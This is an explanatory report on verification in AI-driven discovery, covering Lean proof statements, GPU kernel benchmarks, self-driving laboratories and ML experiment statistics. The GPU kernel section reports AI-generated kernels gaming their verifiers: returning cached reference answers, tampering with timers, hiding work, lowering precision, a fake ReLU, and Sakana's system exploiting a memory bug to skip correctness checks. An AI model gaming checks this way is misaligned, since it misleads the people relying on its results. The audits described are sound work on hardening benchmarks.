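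One paper in OpenAI's release proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. A reader who sees Lean code with a paper could easily assume that Lean has checked the main result, though OpenAI hadn't claimed this. According to Xena, nobody has yet tested the whole release systematically for such problems. A sign error has already led to the retraction of three papers that had no Lean code.

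The mismatch between a theorem and its formal proof can also be more subtle. In November 2026, OpenAI published a preprint on the number of arithmetic operations needed to multiply two n × n matrices. The standard method takes about n³ operations. The preprint claimed that the best possible exponent is exactly 9/4, which would reduce this to about n^2.25. But Torres (2026), in *No. 036* of the newsletter The Hallway Track, points out that the theorem allows methods that use division, while the Lean proof covers only methods without it.

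Division could in principle save operations, so proving that no division-free method beats 9/4 doesn't automatically rule out a better method that uses division. This gap may be easy to close, because Strassen showed in the 1970s how to remove division from many calculations of this kind with little extra computation. Until someone formalizes the removal of division too, readers have to check it themselves.

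The Riemann hypothesis was a favourable case because its formal statement is short and was in Mathlib before the proof existed. Two lines of Lean express that every zero of the zeta function, apart from −2, −4, −6 and so on, has real part 1/2. A theorem about all possible ways to multiply matrices also needs formal definitions of a method and of the number of operations it uses. Each new definition can make the Lean statement differ from the intended theorem.

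Software can catch some of these mistakes. Ganguly and colleagues have one AI agent write each statement before another tries to prove it, so the prover can't choose an easier version. A testing tool also tries specific inputs to see whether a statement is false. Tests like these won't catch a statement that is true and provable but isn't what anyone wanted.

Judging whether a formal statement matches the intended one usually takes someone who knows the subject and can read the formal language. More people may soon be able to do this for their own work, where they know best what they meant to prove. Taylor (2026) argues in *Lean for the working mathematician* that mathematicians with a subscription to a leading AI model can now formally verify their own papers.

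In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) welcome AI and support large-scale formalization, but they worry about calls to formalize everything as quickly as possible. They write that a badly done effort would at best waste resources and would more likely do lasting damage.

### Certified before anyone understands it

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows that a proof can be certified long before people understand it. Torres (2026) reports in *No. 035* that written versions of the argument ran to more than 250,000 pages, which would take 34 years to read at 20 pages a day. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects the proof to stand but thinks distilling its ideas will take years.

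On 24 November, Sahay, Sawin and Silberman proposed the GRH Polymath, an open online project. It is named after the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge's proof also covers for a large family of related functions. Torres lists four goals for the project: coordinate the work of checking and simplifying the proof, write a version that people can read, organize the related literature, and study the new mathematics in the proof.

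Within a day of the release, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) had divided the argument into 14 components and linked them to the Lean code. It locates the main difficulty in a single estimate about sums over prime numbers. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) is a 265-page draft guide written with the help of three AI systems. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from 13 other claims, none of which it fully proves. The complete Lean proof had been certified by then, so the gaps are only in the guide's explanation.

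AI is speeding this work up too. Five days after the original release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, published a Lean proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. Rubinstein's strictest check of this version ran for five hours and used six kernels, all of which accepted the proof. Readers have less to work through in a shorter formal proof, but they may still not understand why the argument works.

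Understanding a proof matters more for adapting its methods than for using its result. If a proof of the Riemann hypothesis were verified, mathematicians and AI systems could use the result in their own proofs immediately. To adapt its methods to a different problem, someone would have to know which ideas made the proof work. An AI system might be able to do that without a human-readable account, in which case slow human understanding would delay mathematicians more than it would delay further discoveries.

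Whether checking is the bottleneck in mathematics therefore depends on what the verifier has to establish. If a discovery only needs a valid proof of a formal statement, extra money will usually achieve more if spent on finding proofs than on running Lean. The main exceptions are training on limited hardware and proofs that consist of huge calculations. If a discovery also needs experts to confirm that the statement is the intended one, or to explain the argument, their time is often the scarcer resource. No experiment has yet measured how many more results extra expert time would produce, but the unexamined statements in OpenAI's release and the years of work expected on the Riemann proof suggest that the shortage is real.

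## Automated optimization of GPU code

A check on GPU code covers only the inputs tested, and its result includes a measured running time, which varies between runs. Checking a proof in Lean, by contrast, covers every case and gives the same result each time.

A GPU kernel is a small program that runs one operation, such as multiplying two matrices, on a graphics processor. (It is unrelated to Lean's proof kernel.) Most of the computing time in AI models goes to running such kernels. Two kernels that calculate the same thing can differ greatly in speed, depending on how they divide up the work and how often they move data to and from memory. For example, a kernel that combines two operations doesn't have to store the result of the first and read it back for the second. Few engineers can write fast kernels, so several groups now use language models to search for them.

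### Compile, compare and time

A verifier typically compiles the kernel, compares its output with that of a trusted reference on sample inputs, and then times both on real hardware. The reference is usually the same operation in PyTorch, a standard software library for AI. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) runs each kernel three times to warm up the processor, then averages the times of ten more runs. The speed-up is the reference's time divided by the kernel's.

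The outputs don't have to match exactly, because computers round numbers, and adding the same numbers in a different order gives a slightly different sum. The usual rule accepts a value if

|output − reference| ≤ a + r × |reference|

KernelBench, a widely used benchmark from Stanford, sets both the absolute tolerance a and the relative tolerance r to 0.0001 for 32-bit numbers. If every correct value is smaller than 0.0001 in magnitude, a kernel that outputs only zeros passes. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (2026) reports two kernels that passed this way, even though no search or training had pushed the model towards exploits.

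Tighter tolerances catch more broken kernels but also reject some correct ones. *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (Shah and Shrestha, 2026) cites an attempt to set a separate tolerance for each operation. This raised the share of broken kernels detected from 73% to 82% but also rejected 20 of 1,882 correct kernels, where the looser rule had rejected none.

Sample inputs can also be too narrow. The ReLU operation replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 had written a ReLU kernel that returned its input unchanged whenever the input had the same shape as the test data. The test data contained no negative numbers, so the kernel passed, with an apparent 374-fold speed-up.

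Other exploits target the verifier's code. Stanford Scaling Intelligence's *KernelBench v0.1* describes kernels that do no work and return a block of memory that still holds the reference's answer. A kernel can also run its calculation in a queue that the timer doesn't measure. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a benchmark that compares kernels with hardware limits, rejected 589 submissions from AI agents, or 14.5% of the total. The most common exploit, in 259 submissions, was calculating at lower precision than the task required. Another 134 tampered with the timing functions, 100 hid work from the timer, and 67 saved the correct answer during the comparison and returned it during the timed runs.

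Simple arithmetic can rule out the most extreme reported speeds. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices takes about 137 billion operations, and NVIDIA's H100 processor can do at most 990 trillion a second at the usual precision for AI. Any kernel that seems to finish in less than 0.138 milliseconds must be skipping work or doing some of it outside the timed period. This test uses no processor time, but it can't catch an exploit that produces a plausible time.

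### Noise and slow baselines

Timing noise can make even a legitimate kernel look faster than it is. Suppose 100 kernels are as fast as the reference, and each measured speed-up has a random error with a standard deviation of 3%. The best of 100 measurements is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner will appear to be about 7.5% faster than the reference. Timing every kernel ten times and averaging the results would lower this to about 2.4% but take 1,000 timings. Timing each kernel once and then the winner ten more times would take 110, and the average of those ten new timings would have no selection bias.

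Averaging works less well when timing errors aren't independent, for example because the processor changes its clock speed partway through a test. *KernelAudit* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) measured the stability of its timings by comparing the speed of each reference program with that of an identical copy. On a shared machine whose clock speed could vary, 394 of the 577 tests were too unstable for the researchers to report a speed-up.

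Very short tasks cause a different problem, because the measured time includes starting the kernel. If starting takes 10 microseconds and the work takes 3, halving the work makes the total only 13% faster. Dozens of the original KernelBench tasks ran for microseconds. Version 0.1 uses larger inputs, and the ReLU task, for instance, now takes about 7 milliseconds instead of 0.013.

Even a precisely measured speedup means little if the reference is slow. Recent NVIDIA processors have special units for multiplying matrices. These units have a fast, slightly less precise mode for 32-bit numbers, which PyTorch uses only if the user changes a setting. KernelBench's standard baseline leaves this setting off, so a kernel that does little more than turn on the fast mode can seem much faster than PyTorch.

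### KernelBench scores under stricter rules

KernelBench has 250 tasks: 100 single operations, 100 short chains of operations and 50 complete neural networks. The original version was easy to exploit. When the evaluation group METR used the benchmark, it removed 43 tasks, including some whose correct output hardly depended on the input. The benchmark's developers have since repaired most of the faulty tasks and replaced a few.

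Zhang and colleagues turned on PyTorch's fast mode and tested each kernel on the original inputs and on those inputs multiplied by 3, 0.01 and −1. The table shows their results for models available in May 2026. Each model wrote five kernels per task without feedback, and the fastest correct one counted.

| Model | Average speed-up of correct kernels | Tasks with a correct kernel | Tasks with a faster kernel than PyTorch |
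|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.88× | 98.4% | 53.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.80× | 90.7% | 51.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.61× | 89.9% | 39.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.60× | 87.9% | 42.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.57× | 94.3% | 40.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.48× | 96.8% | 42.9% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.47× | 93.5% | 40.9% |

Under the usual rules, GPT-5.5's average speedup was 1.43×. Most of the drop came from the faster baseline. On chains of operations, the faster baseline alone lowered GPT-5.5's average from 1.67× to 0.88×, and the extra inputs then lowered it only to 0.85×. On single operations, where shortcuts like the fake ReLU are easiest, the extra inputs mattered more, lowering the average from 1.37× to 1.17×.

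These averages understate how useful the models are, because an engineer would keep PyTorch's version wherever it was faster. GPT-5.5 beat PyTorch on about half the tasks. In a separate test with 16-bit numbers, for which PyTorch uses the fast units automatically, GPT-5.5 averaged 1.63× on chains of operations. But Zhang and colleagues didn't compare the kernels with PyTorch's own compiler, which combines operations automatically and would have been harder to beat on many tasks.

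### Sakana AI's correction

In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced a system that evolved kernels for the KernelBench tasks. The company claimed speed-ups "as high as 10—100x" over PyTorch (quoted in Import AI, 2025) and reported 381× for one operation. Typical speed-ups were much smaller. *The AI CUDA Engineer*, the technical report (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025), gives a median of 1.34× over all 250 tasks, and 1.52× over the 186 tasks where the system at least matched PyTorch.

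Outside users who examined the fastest kernels soon found that some were bogus. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* quotes the company as saying that the system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code" that let it avoid the correctness check in some cases. The system had also found flaws in the benchmark's tasks. Sakana apologized, strengthened its verifier and promised a revised paper. According to Techmeme's summary of a Nikkei Asia report, Sakana's chief executive, David Ha, said preliminary results put the real gains closer to 10% to 100%.

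The revised paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, September 2025), reports that a newer version of the system achieved an average speed-up of 3.13× on 200 KernelBench tasks. Excluding the tasks with known loopholes lowered the average to 1.49×. Some of the exploits had produced false speed-ups of 50× to 120×.

The correction therefore affected the largest speed-ups far more than the typical speed-up, as in the transaction-scheduling search. The revised paper also introduced a benchmark, robust-kbench, which tests kernels with several input configurations. It covers the calculations needed both to train a model and to run one.

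### How many accepted kernels survive an audit

Two audits from 2026 tested kernels that other systems had already accepted. Shah and Shrestha tested 2,638 kernels from a public training set and found that 62.1% failed at least one test. They emphasize a lower figure, the 39.5% that failed a test with no error tolerance, such as whether the kernel gives the same answer on every run.

Most of that 39.5% comes from a single test, which puts infinities and undefined values into the input and requires them to appear in the output wherever PyTorch would produce them. A kernel that replaces them with ordinary numbers can hide a serious fault during training, but its task may never have mentioned such inputs. Without this test, the 39.5% falls to 8.7%, and the 62.1% to 42.9%.

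Li and colleagues audited 716 kernels from seven collections, some of which they had built to contain violations, and six of the verifiers that developers use to check them. Among the kernels that each verifier accepted and the audit could judge, 52% to 67% failed. In the two largest collections, many accepted kernels left the core calculation to existing library code, mostly by calling PyTorch's own operations. The audit's rules forbade this, although the original prompts had not banned it outright. Wrong outputs were far less common, found in only 4% to 10% of accepted kernels in those two collections.

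An engineer who only wants fast code may not mind a library call, but a kernel that uses one isn't a new discovery. The audit also failed roughly 37% of the kernels that human reviewers considered clean, partly because the reviewers allowed library calls that the code openly declared.

The audit also covered 132 published speed-up claims for which Li and colleagues had stable timings of their own. The median claimed speed-up was 1.28×, and the median they measured was 1.09×. They used different hardware and software from the original tests, so the difference doesn't prove that the claims were exaggerated. Only 22 of the 132 kernels passed every check. Of the rest, 24 gave wrong outputs, 69 broke the rule on libraries, and 17 couldn't be settled.

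Stricter checking also left many tasks without an accepted kernel. In another experiment, Li and colleagues used each verifier to choose one kernel per task from a pool of 1,160 candidates for 232 tasks. The existing verifiers accepted a kernel for 40% to 91% of the tasks, but human reviewers judged 15% to 41% of those kernels unsafe. The audit accepted one for only 27% of the tasks, and at most 2 of its 62 choices were unsafe. It rejected 187 candidates and left 789 undecided. A verifier that could decide more of those cases might have found many more good kernels in the same pool.

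### What limits the number of checks

Timing a kernel requires exclusive use of a GPU, because another program running on it would distort the result. Most KernelBench tasks now take 1 to 15 milliseconds in PyTorch, so 13 timed runs of a kernel of similar speed take at most about 0.2 seconds. But Lange, Sun and colleagues report that compiling each kernel takes at least a minute. Compilation can run on CPUs, so a system could compile many kernels in parallel and use the GPU only for the tests. That would raise throughput, but each kernel would still take at least a minute.

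Testing takes longer when a kernel must handle many kinds of input. With 20 input shapes and four sets of values for each, one comparison becomes 80. Speed may also vary with shape, which adds more timings. Zhang and colleagues kept the shapes fixed because programmers often have good reasons to write a kernel for one shape. This saves work, but a kernel that passes may be slow or wrong on other shapes. More thorough checks also take longer. In a rough comparison from one part of Li and colleagues' experiment, the strict audit took a median of about 7.5 minutes, compared with 77 seconds for the usual checks.

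To save processor time, Lange, Sun and colleagues screened kernels with AI judges before running them. In each round, language models proposed eight kernels, three judges checked them for compilation, memory and numerical errors, and only the four most promising were tested on hardware. The judges were right 73% to 82% of the time on small balanced test sets, and filtering raised the share of kernels that passed the hardware tests by up to 30%. If processor time is the limit, filtering could yield up to 1.3 times as many correct kernels from the same hardware, but the language models would have to propose twice as many candidates.

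More checks don't always help. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* describes trying 12 ways of dividing up the work for each of nine kernels. The total gain was 1.2%, and none of the slow kernels became faster than PyTorch. Generating four kernels instead of one tripled the share of useful results but produced no new speed-ups. In Lange, Sun and colleagues' system, by contrast, more attempts kept leading to faster kernels. Their system gave the language model earlier kernels and detailed measurements of where each one spent its time, so each check could improve the next proposal. These results suggest that extra checks help more when the generator can learn from them.

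### Gains in real use

AlphaEvolve has produced kernel improvements that Google uses. Novikov and colleagues (2025) used it to search for better rules for splitting a large matrix multiplication into smaller blocks, for a kernel used in training Gemini. The new rules made the kernel 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. By Amdahl's law, these figures imply that the kernel had taken up about 5% of training time.

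This search avoided most of the errors described above. AlphaEvolve could change how the kernel divided the work but not what it calculated, so every candidate was correct by design. The team searched with half of the input shapes from real workloads and tested the result on the other half. A 1% cut in training time is also harder to fake than a benchmark score, because a kernel that skipped calculations would soon ruin the model.

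*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (Gorantala, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google used AlphaEvolve to speed up a form of encryption which lets a computer process data without being able to read it. The search ran on 100 of Google's TPU chips. Within 24 hours, it made one central operation 2.5 times as fast as the best version by human experts, and two others 1.31 and 1.18 times as fast. The largest gain came from removing an unnecessary conversion between number formats.

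For the first operation, the verifier encrypted random inputs, ran the candidate, decrypted the results and compared them with the expected answers. It also timed the whole operation, so a candidate couldn't earn a high score by speeding up one part and slowing down the rest. A programmer still reviews the best program before merging it into Google's code. Software that could prove the old and new versions equivalent would reduce that work, but Gorantala and colleagues describe proving equivalence as an unsolved research problem. The review adds little delay as long as each search produces only one program to merge.

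Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports progress on a broader task. The company gives each model it releases code that trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled human would need four to eight hours to achieve a speed-up of 4 times.

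Anthropic warns against treating the figure of 52 as a speed-up of real training, because the result depends heavily on how much the starting code can be improved. Code tuned by experts has much less room for improvement, as the 1% cut for Gemini illustrates. The comparison between models is more informative. The correctness checks stayed the same, so a change in the verifier's strictness can't explain the rise from 3 to 52. Better proposals are the most likely reason, though a model that can work for longer may also run more tests.

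Faster GPU kernels matter for AI research because AI systems run on GPUs and use them to test new ideas. Suppose a company trains a model on 10,000 GPUs for 100 days. If a day-long search on 100 GPUs found a kernel that cut the training time by 1%, the search would use 100 GPU-days and free 10,000. The company could use the difference for more experiments, including checks on further kernels, and would save GPU time again on every later training run that used the same kernel.

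## Experimental science

An engineer can time a GPU kernel a hundred times in a few seconds, but repeating a laboratory experiment a hundred times usually requires somebody to make a hundred samples. *RSI for Science* describes the verifier in experimental fields as noisy, delayed, costly and sometimes destructive. For example, engineers measure the strength of a metal bar by pulling it until it breaks, so they can't test the same bar twice.

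Noise makes verification slower because measurements have to be repeated. Suppose each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 10%, and a chemist wants to know whether one recipe gives 5% more product than another. For a 5% difference to be twice its standard error, the chemist has to make and measure 32 samples of each recipe. If each sample takes five minutes, all 64 take about five hours. If each takes a month and the laboratory can run eight at a time, they take eight months.

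*Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik et al., 2026) contrasts mathematics and program search, where checks cost almost nothing, with biomedicine, where each test is slow, costly and only partly informative. Even a clear result from a test in a dish can show that a protein binds to its target, but not that it is safe or treats a disease. Answering those questions requires tests in animals and eventually in people, which can take years and which researchers can't repeat at will.

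Wrong verdicts can therefore go uncorrected for a long time. Cornelio and colleagues give the example of the astronomer Walter Sydney Adams, who claimed in 1924 to have confirmed a prediction of general relativity about the colour of starlight. Both the measurements and the theoretical assumptions were flawed, and critics of Einstein's theory cited the mistake for decades before experiments corrected it.

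### What scientists report

In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) looked for signs that AI is producing more ideas than scientists can test. The team, mainly from Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, combined 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini, an inventory of more than 2,600 specialized AI models, and a survey of 637 researchers in the US and UK. On average, the researchers said AI saved them nearly 7 hours a week, most of which they put back into research. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research over the past two years, and 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown.

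Those later stages include more than laboratory work. Gamble (2026) reports in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* that nearly a quarter of the researchers said their constraint was physical experimentation or data collection. In the physical sciences and engineering, the share was closer to a third.

Checking AI output also takes up some of the time saved. In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Codreanu told Hall that 46% of those who save time spend more than a quarter of it on checking. Someone who saves 7 hours and spends a quarter of them checking keeps just over 5.

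These answers are good evidence of how researchers experience their work, but weaker evidence of what limits discovery. Hall notes that the team recruited through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users. Respondents also estimated their own time savings, and the survey didn't assess the quality of the untested hypotheses, although Codreanu told Gamble that many seem worth considering. A backlog grows whenever ideas are easier to write down than to test. A longer backlog doesn't mean better discoveries are waiting if the extra ideas are no better than the ones a laboratory is already testing.

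A more direct test would give some laboratories extra money for experiments and others the same amount for generating hypotheses, then compare the number of confirmed findings. It would also have to measure the importance of those findings. About half of the researchers said AI encouraged them to choose safer projects, so more of their experiments may succeed while each success matters less.

### One round in a self-driving laboratory

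*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes a self-driving laboratory as automated equipment connected to an algorithm that uses past results to choose the next experiment. *A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories* (2026) reports on a very simple one, which mixes dyes until the liquid absorbs a target amount of light at each wavelength.

The algorithm picks a volume for each dye, a robot dispenses the dyes, and an instrument measures how much light the mixture absorbs. Software then calculates the distance from the target and returns it to the algorithm, which picks the next mixture. The usual algorithm is Bayesian optimization, which fits a statistical model to the results, uses it to predict the outcomes of untried mixtures, and chooses one whose predicted outcome is either promising or very uncertain.

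The laboratory ran six campaigns of 48 rounds each in just over 24 hours total, without human help. Each round took about five minutes, the same pace as the training runs in Karpathy's *autoresearch*. The average error fell from more than 1 unit of absorbance for the first random mixtures to about 0.01. A language model needed fewer rounds than Bayesian optimization to match the target, but six campaigns are too few to settle which is better.

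Dyes mix quickly, and nothing has to grow. Testing proteins takes longer because a laboratory has to make the DNA, use it to produce the protein and then measure what the protein does. Twist Bioscience's *Twist independently evaluated Claude's AI-designed protein binders* reports the company tested 1,260 designs in less than three weeks. That is at least 60 a day, about a fifth of the dye laboratory's throughput of 288. The difference in latency is much larger. Ten successive rounds take less than an hour with dyes but would take about seven months with protein tests at three weeks each.

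### Fewer experiments and cheaper measurements

In *Compressing the Validation Bottleneck*, Hur and Lee (2026) propose an AI agent that would speed up these loops by choosing more informative experiments and predicting costly measurements from cheap ones. They describe a plan to test it but don't have results yet.

One proposed use of an AI agent is to choose experiments for producing antibodies in small tanks of living cells. The agent would use published research, earlier results and the limits of the equipment to choose the temperature, acidity, oxygen level and feeding schedule for the next batch, discarding any settings the laboratory couldn't run. The laboratory would then measure how much antibody the cells made and how good it was.

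*Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) provides some evidence that an agent can choose experiments well. The agent selected reactions from a plate that had already been measured, and saw each result only after selecting that reaction. It typically found the best conditions at around its seventh measurement, whereas random choice would need to cover about half the plate on average. The experiment covered only one plate and one language model, Claude Opus 5. The agent also needed time to think between measurements, which matters if a measurement takes minutes but hardly matters if it takes weeks.

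Some agents may ignore their results altogether. Hur and Lee cite a 2025 study by Gupta, Hartford and Liu, who shuffled the outcomes of experiments before showing them to language-model agents. The agents often chose the same next experiments as they did with unshuffled outcomes. Such an agent may still make good choices from its background knowledge, but it wouldn't benefit from faster verdicts. Hur and Lee plan to pass results through a separate statistical model to measure how much the feedback changes the agent's choices.

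In the second part of the proposal, the agent would use a surrogate verifier. A hardness test, which presses a small point into the metal, is much quicker than a strength test, which pulls a bar apart, and within one family of alloys hardness and strength usually rise and fall together. The agent would predict strength from hardness and order the slower test only when the prediction was uncertain. It would also combine an X-ray measurement, the metal's composition and a standard calculation to estimate which crystal structures the metal contains, replacing some of the slower electron microscopy.

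The savings depend on how much it costs to make each sample. Suppose a hardness test costs 1 unit, a strength test costs 20, and the agent relies on its prediction instead of the strength test for 70% of samples. The average cost of measuring a sample falls from 20 units to 7. But the laboratory still has to print, cut and heat every sample. If this costs another 20 units, the total falls only from 40 to 27, so the same budget covers about 1.5 times as many samples. Choosing samples well enough to need only half as many would save more, because it would also halve the cost of making them.

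A surrogate can also mislead the search. Hur and Lee point out that a hardness test can't detect hidden pores, which make a bar break early. A search for strong metals could therefore settle on hard, porous ones, and the agent would have no evidence that its predictions were wrong unless it kept ordering some strength tests.

New equipment or materials can also make a surrogate unreliable. *When Can a Learned Design Surrogate Be Trusted* (2026) studies this problem for laboratories that handle tiny amounts of liquid. It examines how many new measurements a surrogate needs in a new setting before its error is at most 1.25 times a reference level, the paper's threshold for a usable surrogate. If the old data don't help, the laboratory may do better to drop the surrogate and fit a model to the new measurements alone. Either way, testing the surrogate uses up some of the checks it was supposed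 to save.

### A-Lab's disputed materials

A-Lab, an automated laboratory in Berkeley, shows how software can misread an experiment. In 2023, Szymanski and colleagues reported that it had made 41 new materials out of 58 targets in 17 days. Robots mixed and heated powders, then took an X-ray pattern of each product. Software compared the pattern with the one expected for the target and estimated how much of the target the sample contained. If there was too little, the system could try another recipe.

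In 2024, a group of chemists including Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop re-examined the patterns and argued that A-Lab had found no new materials. They considered the automated analysis unreliable. They also argued that the predicted structures were often wrong because they gave each element its own positions in the crystal, whereas in real materials different elements often share positions at random. Many of the products were probably known materials with this kind of disorder.

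The dispute is about what the robots made and whether it was new, so the robots themselves may have worked perfectly. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) concludes from the case that contact with the physical world does not remove the risk of misinterpretation. Faster analysis wouldn't remove it either. Hur and Lee report that AI models can now analyze some X-ray patterns about 100 times as fast as the usual method. But if the false positive rate stays the same, so does the share of accepted materials that are really new.

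### From protein designs to laboratory tests

In August 2026, Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* reported that Claude models had designed proteins that bind to 14 of 15 targets. Depending on the set-up, 22% to 35% of the designs worked, compared with 10% to 15% in a typical project. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* gives the total as 354 successes from 1,320 designs, or one for every 3.7 tests. At typical rates, a laboratory would need about 7 to 10 tests per success.

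A better surrogate verifier may explain most of this gain. Wilke (2026), in *Anthropic has not solved the peptide-binder design problem*, credits ESMFold2, a new protein structure prediction model that Claude used to score its designs. Anthropic told Claude in its prompt to use the model. If Wilke is right, other designers could get similar hit rates with ESMFold2. Nobody knows how many good designs it rejected, because the rejected designs were never tested in a laboratory.

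The next month, Anthropic and Adaptyv, a company with an automated protein laboratory, announced a design competition with room for more than 5,000 laboratory tests. Adaptyv's rules reserved up to about 15 tests per challenge for each of roughly 30 experienced teams, or up to about 2,250 tests over five challenges. Other entrants had no guaranteed tests, and the organizers used a selection process based on Claude to decide which designs to test.

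This selection is the first stage of an evaluation cascade, and the competition results can't show how many good designs it rejected. The organizers could estimate this by testing a random sample of the rejected designs. For instance, if they tested 200 and 10 worked, about 5% of all the rejected designs would probably work. The competition page doesn't mention such a sample.

Using Claude to select designs also risks shared blind spots, because teams supported by Anthropic had to use Claude in their own work. Torres summarizes an account by one entrant, Yue Shen, whose team had a separate AI agent review its other agents' work. The reviewer helped but couldn't guarantee correct results, because the agents shared assumptions. Shen also notes that the organizers published the selection prompt without documenting the software that runs it. Under the rules, the organizers are to release full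 details after the competition.

The budgets suggest checking isn't always the more expensive step. At about $1 million for 5,000 tests, each test costs roughly $200. In the August project, Claude could spend up to $10,000 on computing per target, according to Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026). A team that spent the full amount on 15 designs would pay $667 per design. Anthropic has since made more than 30 of the models used in this kind of work about four times as fast on average, which could reduce that to around $167.

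Time is a tighter limit, since the August designs took as little as 48 hours of computing, while laboratory tests take weeks. The competition's five challenges ran one after another from 28 September to 31 October. The laboratory had until 30 November to finish the tests, and Adaptyv planned to publish the results on 15 December, so teams had to design proteins for later challenges without seeing the published results of earlier ones.

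### An enzyme system with an unknown function

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced a discovery for which nobody yet had a decisive test. The Express Tribune's *Anthropic says Claude discovered novel enzyme system* (2026) reports that about 950 Claude agents searched a DNA database for 21 hours, looking for unusual enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. They gathered more than 200,000 of these enzymes, identified 3,500 potentially interesting systems and narrowed them to 20.

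One agent noticed a long row of evenly spaced DNA repeats beside the gene for one of the enzymes. CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool, has similar repeats. Further analysis found the enzyme, the repeats and a partner gene together, mainly in viruses that infect bacteria. This suggests that the parts work together, but it doesn't show what they do.

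Human scientists carried out all the laboratory experiments. On 29 September, Bassi (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* that Anthropic still didn't know the enzyme system's function, and this hadn't changed by early October. Somebody has to propose a function before an experiment can test it, so progress depends on good hypotheses as well as laboratory time. Biologists described CRISPR's repeats in 1987 but didn't show that it defends bacteria against viruses until 2007, although few people worked on it at first.

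According to Anthropic, earlier studies had identified the enzyme, but Claude appeared to be the first to connect it with the repeats and the partner gene. The Express Tribune reports that Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR gene editing, reviewed Anthropic's preprint, called the connection "genuinely intriguing" and thought it worth investigating further.

### How much faster experiments could go

Blekhman argues in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* that physical experiments and peer review limit the pace of research. If reading the literature and forming hypotheses take 5% of a project's time, making them 100 times as fast shortens the project by less than 5%.

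That calculation assumes that better hypotheses don't change the number of experiments. Suppose experiments take 70% of the project, and writing and peer review take 25%. If better hypotheses also halved the number of experiments, the project would take about 60% as long. The protein results suggest that such savings are realistic for some tasks, since Claude's designs needed roughly half as many tests per success as typical ones.

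Simulation can replace more experiments only where researchers have good reason to trust the model. Models that predict protein structures, for example, were trained on many thousands of structures that laboratories had already measured. Hall reports that the data needed to simulate larger and more complex experiments are hard to obtain. In fields that rely on such experiments, laboratories may have to run more of them to collect these data before simulation can reduce the number needed.

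Robots can raise throughput, but so far mainly for simple procedures. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that laboratories can automate only a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry, and that work with animals is much harder. Automated laboratories can also be too expensive for many researchers.

The case for faster progress is strongest for tasks like mixing chemicals or finding proteins that bind to a target, where software can choose what to test and a test takes minutes or weeks. It is much weaker for research on whole animals and people. A designer may learn in three weeks that a protein binds to its target, but finding out whether the protein works as a drug can still take years of clinical trials.

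## Machine-learning experiments as checks on AI research

AI research also depends on experiments, but they run on computers and don't require growing cells or preparing samples. To check a new training method, a researcher trains one model with it and one without, keeps everything else the same, and compares the models on data that neither was trained on.

One such comparison proves little, because the same code gives a slightly different score each time it runs. A random seed, the number that starts a program's random choices, sets the model's initial weights and the order of its training data. The researcher therefore runs both versions with several seeds and, if the gain persists, tests it on a larger model.

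### How many runs one comparison takes

Suppose the true gain is δ and scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of σ. Researchers commonly accept a 5% chance of announcing a difference that doesn't exist, and want an 80% chance of detecting one that does (80% power). The number of runs they need of each version is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ/δ)² ≈ 16(σ/δ)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The factor of 2 accounts for the uncertainty in both averages. Before rounding, the multiplier is 15.7, so detecting a gain of half a standard deviation takes about 63 runs of each version, or 126 in total.

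| True gain | Runs of each version | Time for both, five-minute runs | Time for both, one-day runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2σ | 4 | 40 minutes | 8 days |
| σ | 16 | 2 hours 40 minutes | 32 days |
| σ/2 | 63 | 10.5 hours | 126 days |
| σ/4 | 251 | 42 hours | 502 days |

These times are for runs done one after another. The formula treats σ as known, so very small experiments need one or two more runs than the table shows.

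Experiments on the smallest models take very little time. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* describes a contest to train an image classifier as fast as possible. The best starting program took 1.98 seconds, so 126 runs at that speed take about four minutes.

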